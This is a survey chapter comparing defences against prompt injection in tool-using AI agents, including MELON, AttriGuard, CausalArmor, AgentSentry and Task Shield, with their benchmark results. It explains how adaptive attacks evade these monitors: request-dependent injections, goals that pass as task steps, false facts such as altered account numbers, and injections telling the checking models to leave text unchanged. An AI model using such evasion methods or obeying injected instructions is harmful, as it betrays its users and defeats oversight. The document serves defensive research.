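Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, give an example of an action with two causes. A user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The amount in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, the user's request caused the refund but the attacker set the amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection by authority, as an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. They did not test MELON, but they define an injection without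 reference to whether the action depends on the user.

Agents often complete the user's task even when an attack succeeds. *SecPO* (2026), which describes a way to train models against injections, examines 140 attacks that still succeeded against a trained model. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task.

The paired programs of the 2000s were harder to attack than MELON, because one input had to make both programs behave alike. MELON raises an alarm when its two runs agree, so an attacker only needs the same text to affect each run differently. The model has a different task in each run, and a useful model should respond differently to the same document when its task changes. MELON's design therefore doesn't guarantee that *A* ∩ *M*, the set of attacks that work without raising an alarm, is empty.

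### The 2026 retest

He and colleagues tested MELON again while evaluating their own defence, AttriGuard. They adapted the automated attack from the 2025 study and gave it a description of each defence and a record of the calls that defence had blocked. On 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5, no static attack succeeded against MELON. The adaptive attack succeeded in 50 cases (82%) within 200 attempts and in 55 (90%) within 500.

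The 82% that He and colleagues found is based on only 61 cases, so it is consistent with a true rate between about 70% and 90%. They were also comparing MELON with their own defence, which could have biased the test. But their result is close to the 89% that Nasr and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an unfair set-up is unlikely to explain it.

A defence that inspects incoming text did better in the same test, although comparing behaviour was supposed to be harder to evade. This defence, PromptArmor, uses a language model to remove suspected injections from tool results. It let through 30% of attacks within 200 attempts and 31% within 500.

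### The disagreement over static results

The later studies also found that MELON gave Llama 3.3 70B much less protection against static attacks than Zhu and colleagues had reported.

| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | MELON | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, average of four wordings | 28.50% | 1.27% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues, one wording | 35% | 23% | 34% |
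| He and colleagues, average of four wordings | 15.48% | 10.46% | 32% |

Different attack wordings explain at most part of the gap. Both Zhu and He used an attack that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. MELON reduced that attack's success rate from 35.29% to 1.27% in the original test, but only from 11.34% to 7.26% in the later one.

The choice of cases does not explain the gap either. He and colleagues left out attacks that work through the agent's text alone, the largest group that MELON had missed in the original test, so MELON should have done better in their test.

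The cause may lie in how Llama produces tool calls, though He and colleagues did not test this explanation. They noticed that Llama often made small syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, so that the software could not read the call. If this happened in the masked run, the attacker's call would never reach MELON's store, and the monitor would have nothing to match.

The scoring rule can also greatly change the measured attack success rate. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same recorded runs from another benchmark in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, and 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. There is no direct evidence that this kind of scoring error affected the tests of MELON.

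The disagreement affects how much of the 95% on Llama can be attributed to adaptation. In the study that reported this figure, MELON already missed 23% of static attacks, so adaptation explains only the rise from 23% to 95%. On Gemini, both later studies found that MELON missed none or almost none of the static attacks, so almost all of the rise came from adaptation.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Even attacks that nobody had adapted to MELON could get past it if they differed from the usual ones. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues ran their 40 altered workspace cases with a recent model. In the original versions, no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. In the altered versions, seven attacks succeeded without a defence and eight with MELON. A difference of one case means little, but the results show no sign that MELON helped. One attack succeeded with CaMeL, which tracks where each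 piece of data comes from and restricts its use.

*MINE* (2026) proposes a filter for injected text and includes a question-answering test with an attack adapted to that filter. In this test, MELON kept attack success low, but only by discarding the text that the model needed to answer. Accuracy with MELON was 9.80% on one set of questions and 0.86% on a version with longer context.

### AutoDojo

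*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) gives the attacker much less help. This benchmark uses the tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and generates new injections for each combination of agent and defence. The attacker does not know which defence the agent has or exactly what the user will ask. It has six rounds of revision to find one injection that works across several requests. After each round, it learns only how many times the injection succeeded, not how many times it failed.

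Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. They did not include MELON, but the results show what a less informed attacker can do. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Method | Static attack | *AutoDojo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Flags text that resembles an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected injections from text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
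| ProtectAI | Flags text that resembles an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks calls against a plan and removes conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, the *AutoDojo* attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks given the same number of trials on the agent. The model also made a large difference, as PIGuard allowed only 4.6% of attacks to succeed with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *CounterSteer* (2026) later used *AutoDojo* to compare defences and found that defences based on prompts alone collapsed.

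Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the request left open. In some requests, the user specifies the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user provides. In others, the user specifies the action, but a detail comes from outside content, as in the bill-paying task. In the most open requests, even the action comes from outside content, as with the to-do list.

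Defences worked best when the request was precise. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% of those that left the action open. The static attack showed the same pattern without a defence, succeeding in 87.5% of the most open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. When a user asks the agent to follow a document, an injection can look like ordinary content of that document, so a filter has little to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict the agent's actions, did not show this pattern, and attack success with them stayed at or below 11% in every group.

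MELON tends to fail differently on open requests, where its false alarms occurred. It may stop many attacks on these tasks, but only by also stopping the legitimate work.

### What a real attacker would know

The mild rewording attack that succeeded against MELON in only 4.6% of cases came from *AutoDojo*, the attacker Ma and colleagues used to test ROPE. The gap between 4.6% and results of 82% or more shows how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker knows and can try, although the models and cases also differed.

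He and colleagues contrast their adaptive attacker with a "realistic" one, who knows neither the request nor the defence and cannot watch the agent run. Nasr and colleagues show that a powerful attacker can break MELON, but their results do not predict how often a stranger's email would hijack an agent that MELON protects.

Attackers can easily learn MELON's design, because Zhu and colleagues published the method and the code, but this knowledge seems less useful than feedback. The attacker that succeeded in 76% of cases knew nothing about MELON, but it could make hundreds of attempts against a MELON-protected agent and see the results. *SIEVE* (2025), by contrast, reports a test of a different defence in which the attacker knew the scoring rules and the result of an earlier attempt, but could rewrite each injection only once. Attack success rose from 5.94% to 7.5%.

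An attacker normally gets no such feedback from a victim's private agent. But if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, much as Wagner and Soto's attacker could study machines similar to the target. The injection then has to work on the victim's agent too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites a large contest in which attacks often failed to transfer between open models and the leading commercial ones. Practising on the same commercial model would avoid that problem, but none of these studies measured how often an injection developed against one copy of MELON works on another user's agent.

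The user's exact request is harder for an attacker to learn. It matters more for MELON than for a text filter, because evading MELON depends on how the agent behaves when it has the request. An attacker may still be able to guess the kind of request. Zhang and colleagues assume that a buyer in a dispute knows what decisions the evidence will inform, but does not know the user's instructions. Similarly, someone who sends an invoice can expect a request to pay it. It is unknown how well an attack on MELON would work across many such requests.

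The number of attempts was less of an obstacle. In the 2026 retest of MELON, half of the successful attacks with the smaller budget took 10 attempts or fewer, and raising the budget by 300 attempts added only five successes. Even so, a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, reports its results by number of attempts.

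A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) describes a test of a defence with an attack program that learns from its successes. In most set-ups the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper explicitly does not count this as evidence of robustness. Designers who test their own defences face a similar problem. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 researchers broke 13 defences for image classifiers, all of which the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

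## Testing what caused a tool call

MELON masks the user's request and checks whether a tool call reappears. Adaptive attackers got past it with injections whose effect depended on the request. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the request but weakens the outside text's power to steer the agent, then blocks any call that disappears. If a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and save the summary, for example, the page might contain an instruction to message a stranger. With the page's instructions weakened, the agent should still propose saving the summary but not sending the message.

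### Control effect and control potency

Legitimate calls often need outside text too, since a banking agent cannot pay a bill without reading the account number. He and colleagues therefore separate the information a text supplies from the control it exerts. They imagine an ideal version of the text that keeps every fact relevant to the task but cannot steer the agent. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the agent proposes the call *c* with the real text, and *p*₀(*c*) the probability with the ideal version. The request and the agent's past actions are the same in both. The control effect of the text on *c* is

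CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

If the agent proposes an injected payment with probability 0.9 after reading the real text and 0.01 after reading the ideal version, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. For a payment the user asked for, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.85, so the effect is about 0.06.

A monitor cannot build a separate ideal version for each call. It would have to remove whatever steers the agent towards that call, and finding this is the problem it is trying to solve. The solution is to weaken steering in general, before looking at any particular call. Control potency describes how much steering there is to weaken. If *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the sets of tool calls it might propose with the real text, and *P*₀ the distribution with the ideal version, then

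CP = KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) = Σ *P*(*C*) log (*P*(*C*) / *P*₀(*C*)),

where the sum runs over every possible set of calls *C*. Control potency is zero if steering makes no difference. In the example of the injected payment, if the only alternative is to make no call, it is 0.9 × log 90 + 0.1 × log (0.1/0.99), or about 3.8.

AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the text to approximate the ideal version, then checks whether the agent still proposes the call instead of measuring the difference in probabilities. It calculates neither quantity because many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities and nobody can write the ideal text.

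### Replay, rewriting and matching

At each step, the agent proposes its next tool calls as usual. Before those calls run, AttriGuard gives the same agent a second version of the history, with the same request and past actions but with every tool result rewritten. The agent then proposes its next calls again.

The test keeps past actions fixed because two runs of an agent tend to diverge. One run might look up the hotel first and the other the flight, and every later mismatch would then look as if an injection had caused it. When both versions have the same past actions, a difference at the current step comes mostly from the rewriting.

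The rewriting has three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns code-like structures into prose | A data record with an amount and a recipient becomes a sentence that states both |
| 2 | Also turns direct address into third-person statements | "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report |
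| 3 | Also weakens reasons and justifications | A payment "required" for the task becomes one that the text claims is relevant to it |

All three levels are meant to preserve the facts. He and colleagues claim that each level weakens a different way of steering an agent, but not that each is certain to lower control potency.

The matching test compares each proposed call with the calls from the second run. If none uses the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call. If one uses the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the call goes ahead. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. This step allows harmless variation, such as different wording in a summary. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task, whereas MELON stops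 the agent.

An agent might also make three independent calls in one step during the normal run but spread them over several steps in the replay. AttriGuard would wrongly block the postponed calls, so both runs include an instruction to make independent calls together.

### How the logic differs from MELON's

A tool call that reappears in MELON's masked run does not depend on the user's request, whereas one that fails AttriGuard's test depends on steering by outside text and may also depend on the request.

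| | Depends on outside content | Does not depend on outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the request | Booking a hotel if its rating is high enough, or a hijacked call that works only alongside the request. MELON allows both. AttriGuard allows a call that needs only the content's facts and flags one that needs its steering. | Changing an address to one the user typed. Both monitors allow it. |
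| Does not depend on the request | A typical benchmark injection with a complete task of its own. Both monitors flag it. | A call the agent makes out of habit, such as checking the date. MELON flags it if it reappears in the masked run. AttriGuard allows it. |

Much of an agent's useful work depends on both the user's purpose and outside text that supplies a detail such as a rating, an account number or a file name. A monitor that deleted the outside text and blocked any tool call the agent no longer made would stop most of this work, so AttriGuard needs to distinguish text that supplies facts from text that steers the agent.

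AttriGuard can still catch a hijacked call that depends on both the user's request and the outside text, as long as the injection has to steer the agent. In Wagner and Soto's terms, its accepted set *A* contains roughly the calls the agent would make from the user's request and the facts in the outside text. An attacker can write some of those facts, so *A* overlaps *M*, the set of harmful calls, if a false or misleading fact is enough to produce a harmful call.

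### Static results, utility and cost

He and colleagues reported that no static attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo, with four models and four attack wordings. They used level 2 for these tests. For two of the models, they also compared it with other defences:

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.61% | 42.72% | 16.89% |
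| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 54.35% | 34.70% | 0.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 38.04% | 42.52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 67.39% | 52.32% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.78% | 47.70% | 15.48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 54.35% | 45.49% | 10.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 36.96% | 39.26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 54.35% | 48.02% | 0% |

When the agent ran on Gemini, it completed nine more of the 92 harmless tasks with AttriGuard than without it. These tasks contained no attacks to block, but the added instruction to make independent calls together may have helped. When the agent ran on Llama, it completed five fewer tasks with AttriGuard. Most of the loss was in travel planning, where a task can need up to 18 calls. Each legitimate call has to pass its own test, so longer tasks give the monitor more chances to make a mistake.

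An ablation test with GPT-4.1-mini shows what each part of the design contributes. It used one of the stronger static attacks, which names the tool the agent should call.

| Version of AttriGuard | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (level 2) | 70.59% | 66.96% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 76.47% | 69.57% | 12.17% |
| Level 3 | 67.65% | 67.39% | 0% |
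| Exact matching, no judge | 64.71% | 63.04% | 0% |
| No instruction to make calls together | 67.65% | 64.35% | 0.43% |
| Agent works only from the rewritten text | 61.76% | 54.35% | 0% |

Security improved most between level 1 and level 2. This attack apparently depended heavily on addressing the agent directly, since turning those passages into third-person statements stopped it. The last row shows why AttriGuard uses two runs. An agent that works only from rewritten text is just as secure, but the rewriting can obscure details it needs for the user's task.

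The differences in benign utility are less certain. The percentages match a test with 34 harmless tasks and 230 attacks, which would mean levels 2 and 3 differ by one harmless task. The 12.17% at level 1 would be 28 successful attacks, too many to attribute to chance.

AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 with Llama. CaMeL took 165 seconds with Gemini and 105 with Llama. With Llama, AttriGuard doubled the agent's input tokens, from about 22,800 to 45,400. With Gemini they hardly rose, because the undefended agent used many tokens on the attacker's task. These counts leave out the tokens used by the models that rewrite the text and judge the calls.

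### Adaptive attacks and goals that fit the task

For the adaptive test, He and colleagues switched to level 3. With Gemini, the same well-informed attack program succeeded against AttriGuard in four of the 61 cases (6.56%), much less often than it had against MELON and the text filter PromptArmor. Raising the budget from 200 to 500 attempts per case produced no further successes. With Llama, the attack succeeded against AttriGuard in six cases (9.84%), compared with 15 for the best of the other three defences tested, a version of Llama trained to resist injections.

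A sample of 61 leaves a wide margin of error, from about 2% to 16% for Gemini and 4% to 20% for Llama. Even so, the gap between AttriGuard and MELON on Gemini is far too large to be due to sampling error. Some of the optimised injections contained instructions for the rewriting and judging models to leave the text unchanged. These attempts failed, possibly because each model has a narrow task and receives little text.

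Every successful attack aimed to make the agent open a particular website. An agent gathering information might reasonably open a page that promises more of it, so the attack program could remove the commanding language and leave only a hint that the page was relevant. This left little steering for AttriGuard to weaken, and the agent still made the call in the replay.

The success rates therefore depend on how many of the 61 cases had a goal that could pass for a step in the user's task. AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goal in each case, so the attack program could change only the wording. A real attacker can also choose the goal, as Wagner and Soto did when they changed theirs to get past pH. An attacker who can guess what users will ask may look for a harmful action that fits the request. No test of AttriGuard has measured how often such an action exists.

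### When the user delegates the decision

He and colleagues left out cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action or argument that the attacker wants, such as when the agent has to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit. They also left out attacks that work through the agent's text alone. Together, these exclusions removed four of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. If every excluded attack had succeeded, the static attack success rate would have been about 6.6% instead of zero.

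The test kept cases of partial delegation. For example, a user might ask the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine which of them the agent emails, but the user gave the page no further control, so AttriGuard is supposed to catch an injection that makes the agent email Carol.

He and colleagues argue that AttriGuard makes no mistake when it allows a fully delegated action, because the user's request caused it. That is convincing for the to-do list, where the user agreed to whatever the list contained, but less so for a bill. A user who says "pay this bill" means to pay the company that issued it, even if an attacker has changed the account number in the file. The user's request causes the payment whether the bill is genuine or altered, so even a perfect test of causation would not protect the user. To tell the two bills apart,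 a monitor needs other information, such as an account number that the company used before.

MELON therefore blocks both versions of such a bill, while AttriGuard has no basis for blocking either. *ActGuard*, which also traces calls to the text behind them, explicitly tells its checking model that an account number for a bill the user wants to pay is not an injection. This rule keeps the agent useful, but it also lets an altered number through.

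### CausalArmor

Instead of rewriting the outside text, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove parts of the input and measure how the probability of a call changes. Their monitor checks only privileged calls, which can have serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or changing a file. Let *Y* be the proposed call, |*Y*| its length in tokens and *C* everything the model has received. The influence of a part *X*, which is either the user's request or one tool result, is

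Δ(*X*) = (log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)) / |*Y*|.

Writing *U* for the request, CausalArmor flags a tool result *S* if

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ.

At the default setting, τ = 0, CausalArmor flags any tool result that influences the call more than the user's request does. Another model then removes the instructions from that result, and CausalArmor blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which may already contain the injected plan. The agent proposes its next call from the remaining context.

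The formula resembles control effect, but it removes a result's facts along with its steering. Removing a bill also removes the account number, which may lower the probability of a legitimate payment more than removing the user's request does. A flag only causes the text to be cleaned, though, so the payment can still go ahead if the number is kept.

Removing one result at a time can also miss influence that several results share. If two results contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears decisive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence this way, but they consider it difficult because instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate their influence in one place. They suggest testing groups of results together.

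They also prove an upper limit on the chance that an agent takes a harmful action during a task of *T* steps:

*P*(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* × *m* × exp(−(β + γ)).

Here *m* is the number of harmful actions available, β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the suspect text is absent, and γ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. The proof assumes that β and γ are positive, and therefore that the monitor found the injection and the cleaning worked, both of which an attacker would try to prevent.

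Most commercial models do not provide the probabilities, so a smaller open model calculates them. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping this model's identity secret or changing the model regularly, because an attacker who knew which model it was could practise on a copy. Wagner and Soto had assumed that attackers would learn such details.

On AgentDojo, CausalArmor's average attack success rate was 0.29% across all models and attacks. In a harder test, an attacking language model could read the agent's conversation with a customer and then alter the product catalogue of a simulated shop. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.87% to 3.65%, while benign utility fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%. The attacker adapted to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues do not describe it as knowing how CausalArmor worked, so the result is not directly comparable with AttriGuard's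 6.56%.

### AgentSentry

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both the request and the outside text. After each tool result, the monitor compares up to four runs from the same point, without carrying out any of the proposed calls:

| | Original tool results | Results with instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The agent's actual proposal, *a* | Does *a* survive? |
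| Neutral probe | A call that the text alone produces, *b* | Does *b* survive? |

The probe asks the model whether anything in the results tries to direct the agent. If so, the model quotes the passage and gives the call that would follow. Ordinary software removes the quoted passages, so no second model has to rewrite the text. If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which a call appears, the two scores that matter most are

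*S*ᴸ = *p*(*a* | request, original) − *p*(*a* | request, cleaned)

*S*ᴹ = *p*(*b* | probe, original) − *p*(*b* | probe, cleaned).

AgentSentry raises an alarm when both are positive. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so each share was either 0 or 1. AgentSentry can also raise an alarm because of a trend over three tool results, or because a proposal matches a harmful call the probe exposed earlier.

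In one case, a user asked the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's email. The probe exposed the instruction straight away, but the agent first looked up a contact and created the event, and it still proposed both calls when the instruction was removed. Its third proposal was to read the unread email, which it did not propose without the instruction. AgentSentry raised an alarm only at that point, and the agent finished arranging the lunch from the cleaned text.

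Continuing in this way let the agent complete 92.32% of user tasks in a test with 560 workspace attacks, compared with 55.36% when an alarm ended the run. No attack succeeded with either version.

### Tests by rivals and outsiders

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and CausalArmor on a newer release of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. They had an interest in promoting their own monitor, but their comparison is the broadest of the three. The attack success rates below are averages over three attack wordings.

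| Model | Monitor | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AttriGuard | 4.15% | 25.77% |
| GPT-4o | CausalArmor | 12.23% | 57.73% |
| GPT-4o | AgentSentry | 0% | 2.06% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AttriGuard | 1.54% | 20.62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CausalArmor | 12.95% | 45.36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AgentSentry | 0% | 5.15% |
| Qwen3-Max | AttriGuard | 7.26% | 23.71% |
| Qwen3-Max | CausalArmor | 12.02% | 65.98% |
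| Qwen3-Max | AgentSentry | 0% | 4.12% |

The averages slightly overstate AttriGuard's failures because they give the three wordings equal weight. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 665, 140 and 144 cases, one for each wording. Of those 949 cases, attacks succeeded in 34 with GPT-4o, 12 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 55 with Qwen3-Max, or between 1.3% and 5.8%.

No static attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in the earlier test by He and colleagues, but 101 attacks succeeded in this one. All but one of the 101 used two AgentDojo wordings that He and colleagues had also tested, so unfamiliar wordings do not explain the difference. However, the two tests used different models, and Zhang and colleagues used all 949 cases, including the kinds that the earlier test had excluded. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it was bound to miss attacks that work through the agent's text.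 The earlier exclusions may account for much of the difference, but the published figures do not show which cases the successful attacks came from.

The false positive rates also overstate how often monitors stop agents from finishing harmless tasks, because they count every harmless task in which a monitor intervened, even if the agent still finished it. With GPT-4o, AttriGuard intervened in 25 of 97 harmless tasks, but the agent completed only five fewer than it did without a defence.

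AttriGuard did much worse on 96 longer tasks that Zhang and colleagues designed, in which an injection might take effect many steps later, pass through the agent's memory or be spread over several sources. Attacks succeeded in 71 of these tasks with AttriGuard, 37 with CausalArmor and 11 with AgentSentry. In half of the tasks, the attack kept the email and recipient that the user wanted but made the agent collect too much information for the message. The final call looks like the one the user asked for. Holding past actions fixed may make this kind of attack harder to detect, because the replay includes whatever the agent has already collected.

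*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tests AttriGuard, using its original code, in a different setting, where an agent chooses among entries in a registry. The loss on harmless cases, 6.9%, was of the same order as the protection AttriGuard gave. With an open model as the judge, AttriGuard's verdict varied on 16% of inputs when the same input was repeated, so a blocked attack might get through on a second attempt. The paper also proposes its own defence and cautions that the systems it compares enforce different rules.

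Neither comparison repeated the optimised attack on AttriGuard, so the adaptive rates of 6.56% and 9.84% still come only from its designers' own test. There is less evidence on how AgentSentry performs under adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 altered attacks aimed at its mechanisms; 19 worked on an undefended agent and two on an agent defended by AgentSentry. They did not report using a program to revise each attack hundreds of times. Both successful attacks supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no instruction for the monitor to remove, so AgentSentry has the same difficulty with them that AttriGuard has with an altered bill.

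AgentSentry's overhead is similar to that of other monitors that replay the agent. On harmless tasks, it raised the average time from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and increased token use two and a half times. Attacked workspace tasks took 50.1 seconds with AgentSentry, 53.2 with AttriGuard and 26.4 without a defence.

### Later causal tests

*ActGuard*, from September 2026, describes a narrower test. When the agent chooses an unexpected tool, the monitor removes one outside passage at a time and measures whether that tool becomes less likely relative to the most likely expected one. Another model then checks the suspicious passages, and the monitor hides only those that this model confirms as injections. On AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful outside instruction, GPT-4o-mini completed 48.33% of harmless tasks with ActGuard and 46.67% without it. Attack success fell from 51.07% to 2.14%.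 MELON had stopped nearly all the legitimate work on that benchmark, but ActGuard's results show that a causal test does not have to treat every outside instruction as an attack. The paper reports no direct comparison with AttriGuard, CausalArmor or AgentSentry, because the researchers had no controlled way to run one when they fixed their set-up. Its adaptive test used a fixed wording aimed at the checking model, and 1.55% of those attacks succeeded.

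The same kind of test can also find the cause of harm afterwards. For agents with poisoned long-term memory, *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes removing stored entries one at a time and rerunning the agent until the harm disappears. Removing an entry does not show that it caused the harm if something else is enough to produce the same result. In three of the four cases the method left unexplained, the model kept producing identifiers for patient records after the poisoned entry was gone, because it could assemble them from other clinical text.

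Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, instead changed the model's internal activity directly. They found a direction in that activity that separates instructions from data, then swapped the activity along it between pairs of prompts that called for different tools. In the later layers of a small Qwen model, this swap changed between 82% and 98% of tool choices, while swapping all the other activity changed between 4% and 7%. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, attack success rose to 65.4% when they replaced the whole internal state of an agent that had resisted an injection with that of a hijacked agent.

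Editing the model's internal state gives more direct evidence of what caused a call than a replay does, because the text stays the same and only the internal state changes. But it requires access to the model's inner workings, which users of commercial models do not have. Edits based on one source of outside text also worked poorly on other sources, and the attacks were not adaptive except where Yu and colleagues said they were.

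## Comparing actions with an expected plan or a record of normal use

Some monitors run the agent only once and compare each proposed tool call with what the user's request seems to require, or with a record of what the agent normally does. Those that use a record are the closest descendants of the detector that Forrest and colleagues built for system calls.

### Expectations derived from the request

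Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, judge a tool call by whether it serves the user. A language model extracts the user's tasks from the request and keeps them in a list. It then extracts the instructions from every later message, including the tool results and the agent's own plans, and scores how much each instruction contributes to each task. If *c*(*e*, *t*) is the contribution, between 0 and 1, of instruction *e* to task *t*, the total is

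*C*(*e*) = Σ *c*(*e*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the user's tasks. Checking which meeting rooms are free scores highly if the user wants to book one, although the check books nothing. If the total is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks, so the agent can try again.

Only the user's messages can add tasks to the list. However, the scoring model also considers outside text, as it must when the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list. An item that an attacker adds to the to-do list then contributes to the request as much as any other. The threshold of zero is also lenient, since an instruction passes if it contributes even slightly.

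With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest static attack from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The published percentages correspond to 13 successful attacks, nine of them against the banking agent, where an injected payment can resemble one the user wanted. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could exploit the language models Task Shield relies on, but they did not test any such attacks.

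ActGuard predicts only one step ahead, because an agent's later steps depend on results it has not yet received. With GPT-4o-mini, its short lists of likely next tools were right 65.89% of the time without an attack and 61.07% under attack. Plans for a whole task matched the agent's trajectory only 10.17% of the time without an attack and never under attack, though this is a harsher test because one wrong step makes the whole plan count as wrong. Because even the short lists are often wrong, ActGuard treats an unexpected tool as a reason for a closer check.

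The agent writes this list itself, at the same time as its current tool call and from a history that includes outside text. The list for the next call is therefore complete before the current call returns its result, so an injection in that result cannot affect the next comparison, though it can affect later ones. The agent is instructed to leave out tools that would only serve a goal found in outside content, but a hijacked agent might not comply.

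Even when a call uses an expected tool, ActGuard searches the outside text for the source of the call's arguments and passes what it finds to a separate checking model. On AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, attack success was 3.0% with this check and 24.5% without it.

In static tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 0.42% of attacks succeeded against ActGuard, and benign utility was about the same as without a defence. Besides the test of wording aimed at the checking model, *ActGuard* reports one that repeated an injection many times to crowd out other evidence. Attack success did not rise, but the agent completed fewer user tasks. Neither test used an attack program that revised its injections in response to the monitor.

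### Training the agent to make the comparison

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the AttriGuard group) describes RETA, which builds the comparison into the agent instead of using a separate monitor. RETA trains the agent to write out its reasoning before each call. The agent has to identify anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect it, and justify the planned call from the user's request alone. During training, it earns one reward for not completing the attacker's task, another for completing the user's task, and a smaller one for sound reasoning.

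Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for succeeding and for using strategies that its earlier attacks did not cover. In a pilot experiment without the reward for variety, the generated attacks clustered around two templates. After the agent trained on them, the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

An attacker cannot change the user's request, but the model that reasons about it has just read the attacker's text. The results below are averages over five static and six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo:

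| Model | Attacks | No defence | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Static | 33.3% | 2.90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 32.1% | 2.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Static | 13.5% | 1.76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 14.2% | 3.75% |

These are the best adaptive results among the defences in this group, but the attackers were fairly weak. He, Wang and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Even so, the adaptive attacks succeeded against the undefended models only about as often as static attacks. Against MELON with Qwen, their success rate averaged 20.8%, whereas the attack program of Nasr and colleagues reached 95% with a larger model. The most effective attack on RETA succeeded in three of the 40 Qwen cases, compared with 23 without a defence. With so few cases, the attack's true success rate could be from about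 3% to 20%.

In some of the successful attacks, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out. The agent also made the opposite error, rejecting outside details that the user's task required.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, object more generally to defences that let a language model decide whether an action goes ahead when that model may read the attacker's text. Their monitor mostly uses fixed rules. It allows a payment or message if the user named the recipient, or if a tool returned the recipient in a structured field, such as the sender of an email, rather than in free text. In tests on AgentDojo with three models, the standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target. This protection assumes that attackers can rarely write to the structured fields. Designs that fix the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text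 are stricter but less flexible.

### Learned profiles of tool use

A monitor that uses a learned profile does not need to interpret the user's request. *TraceAegis* describes a profile that, like stide, records the order of calls. The monitor uses traces of normal use to sort an agent's tools into levels. A clinic's agent might look up a patient's symptoms, then analyse the description, then consult tools for particular departments. The department tools share a level because their order varies. The monitor flags a trace that consults a department before looking up the symptoms.

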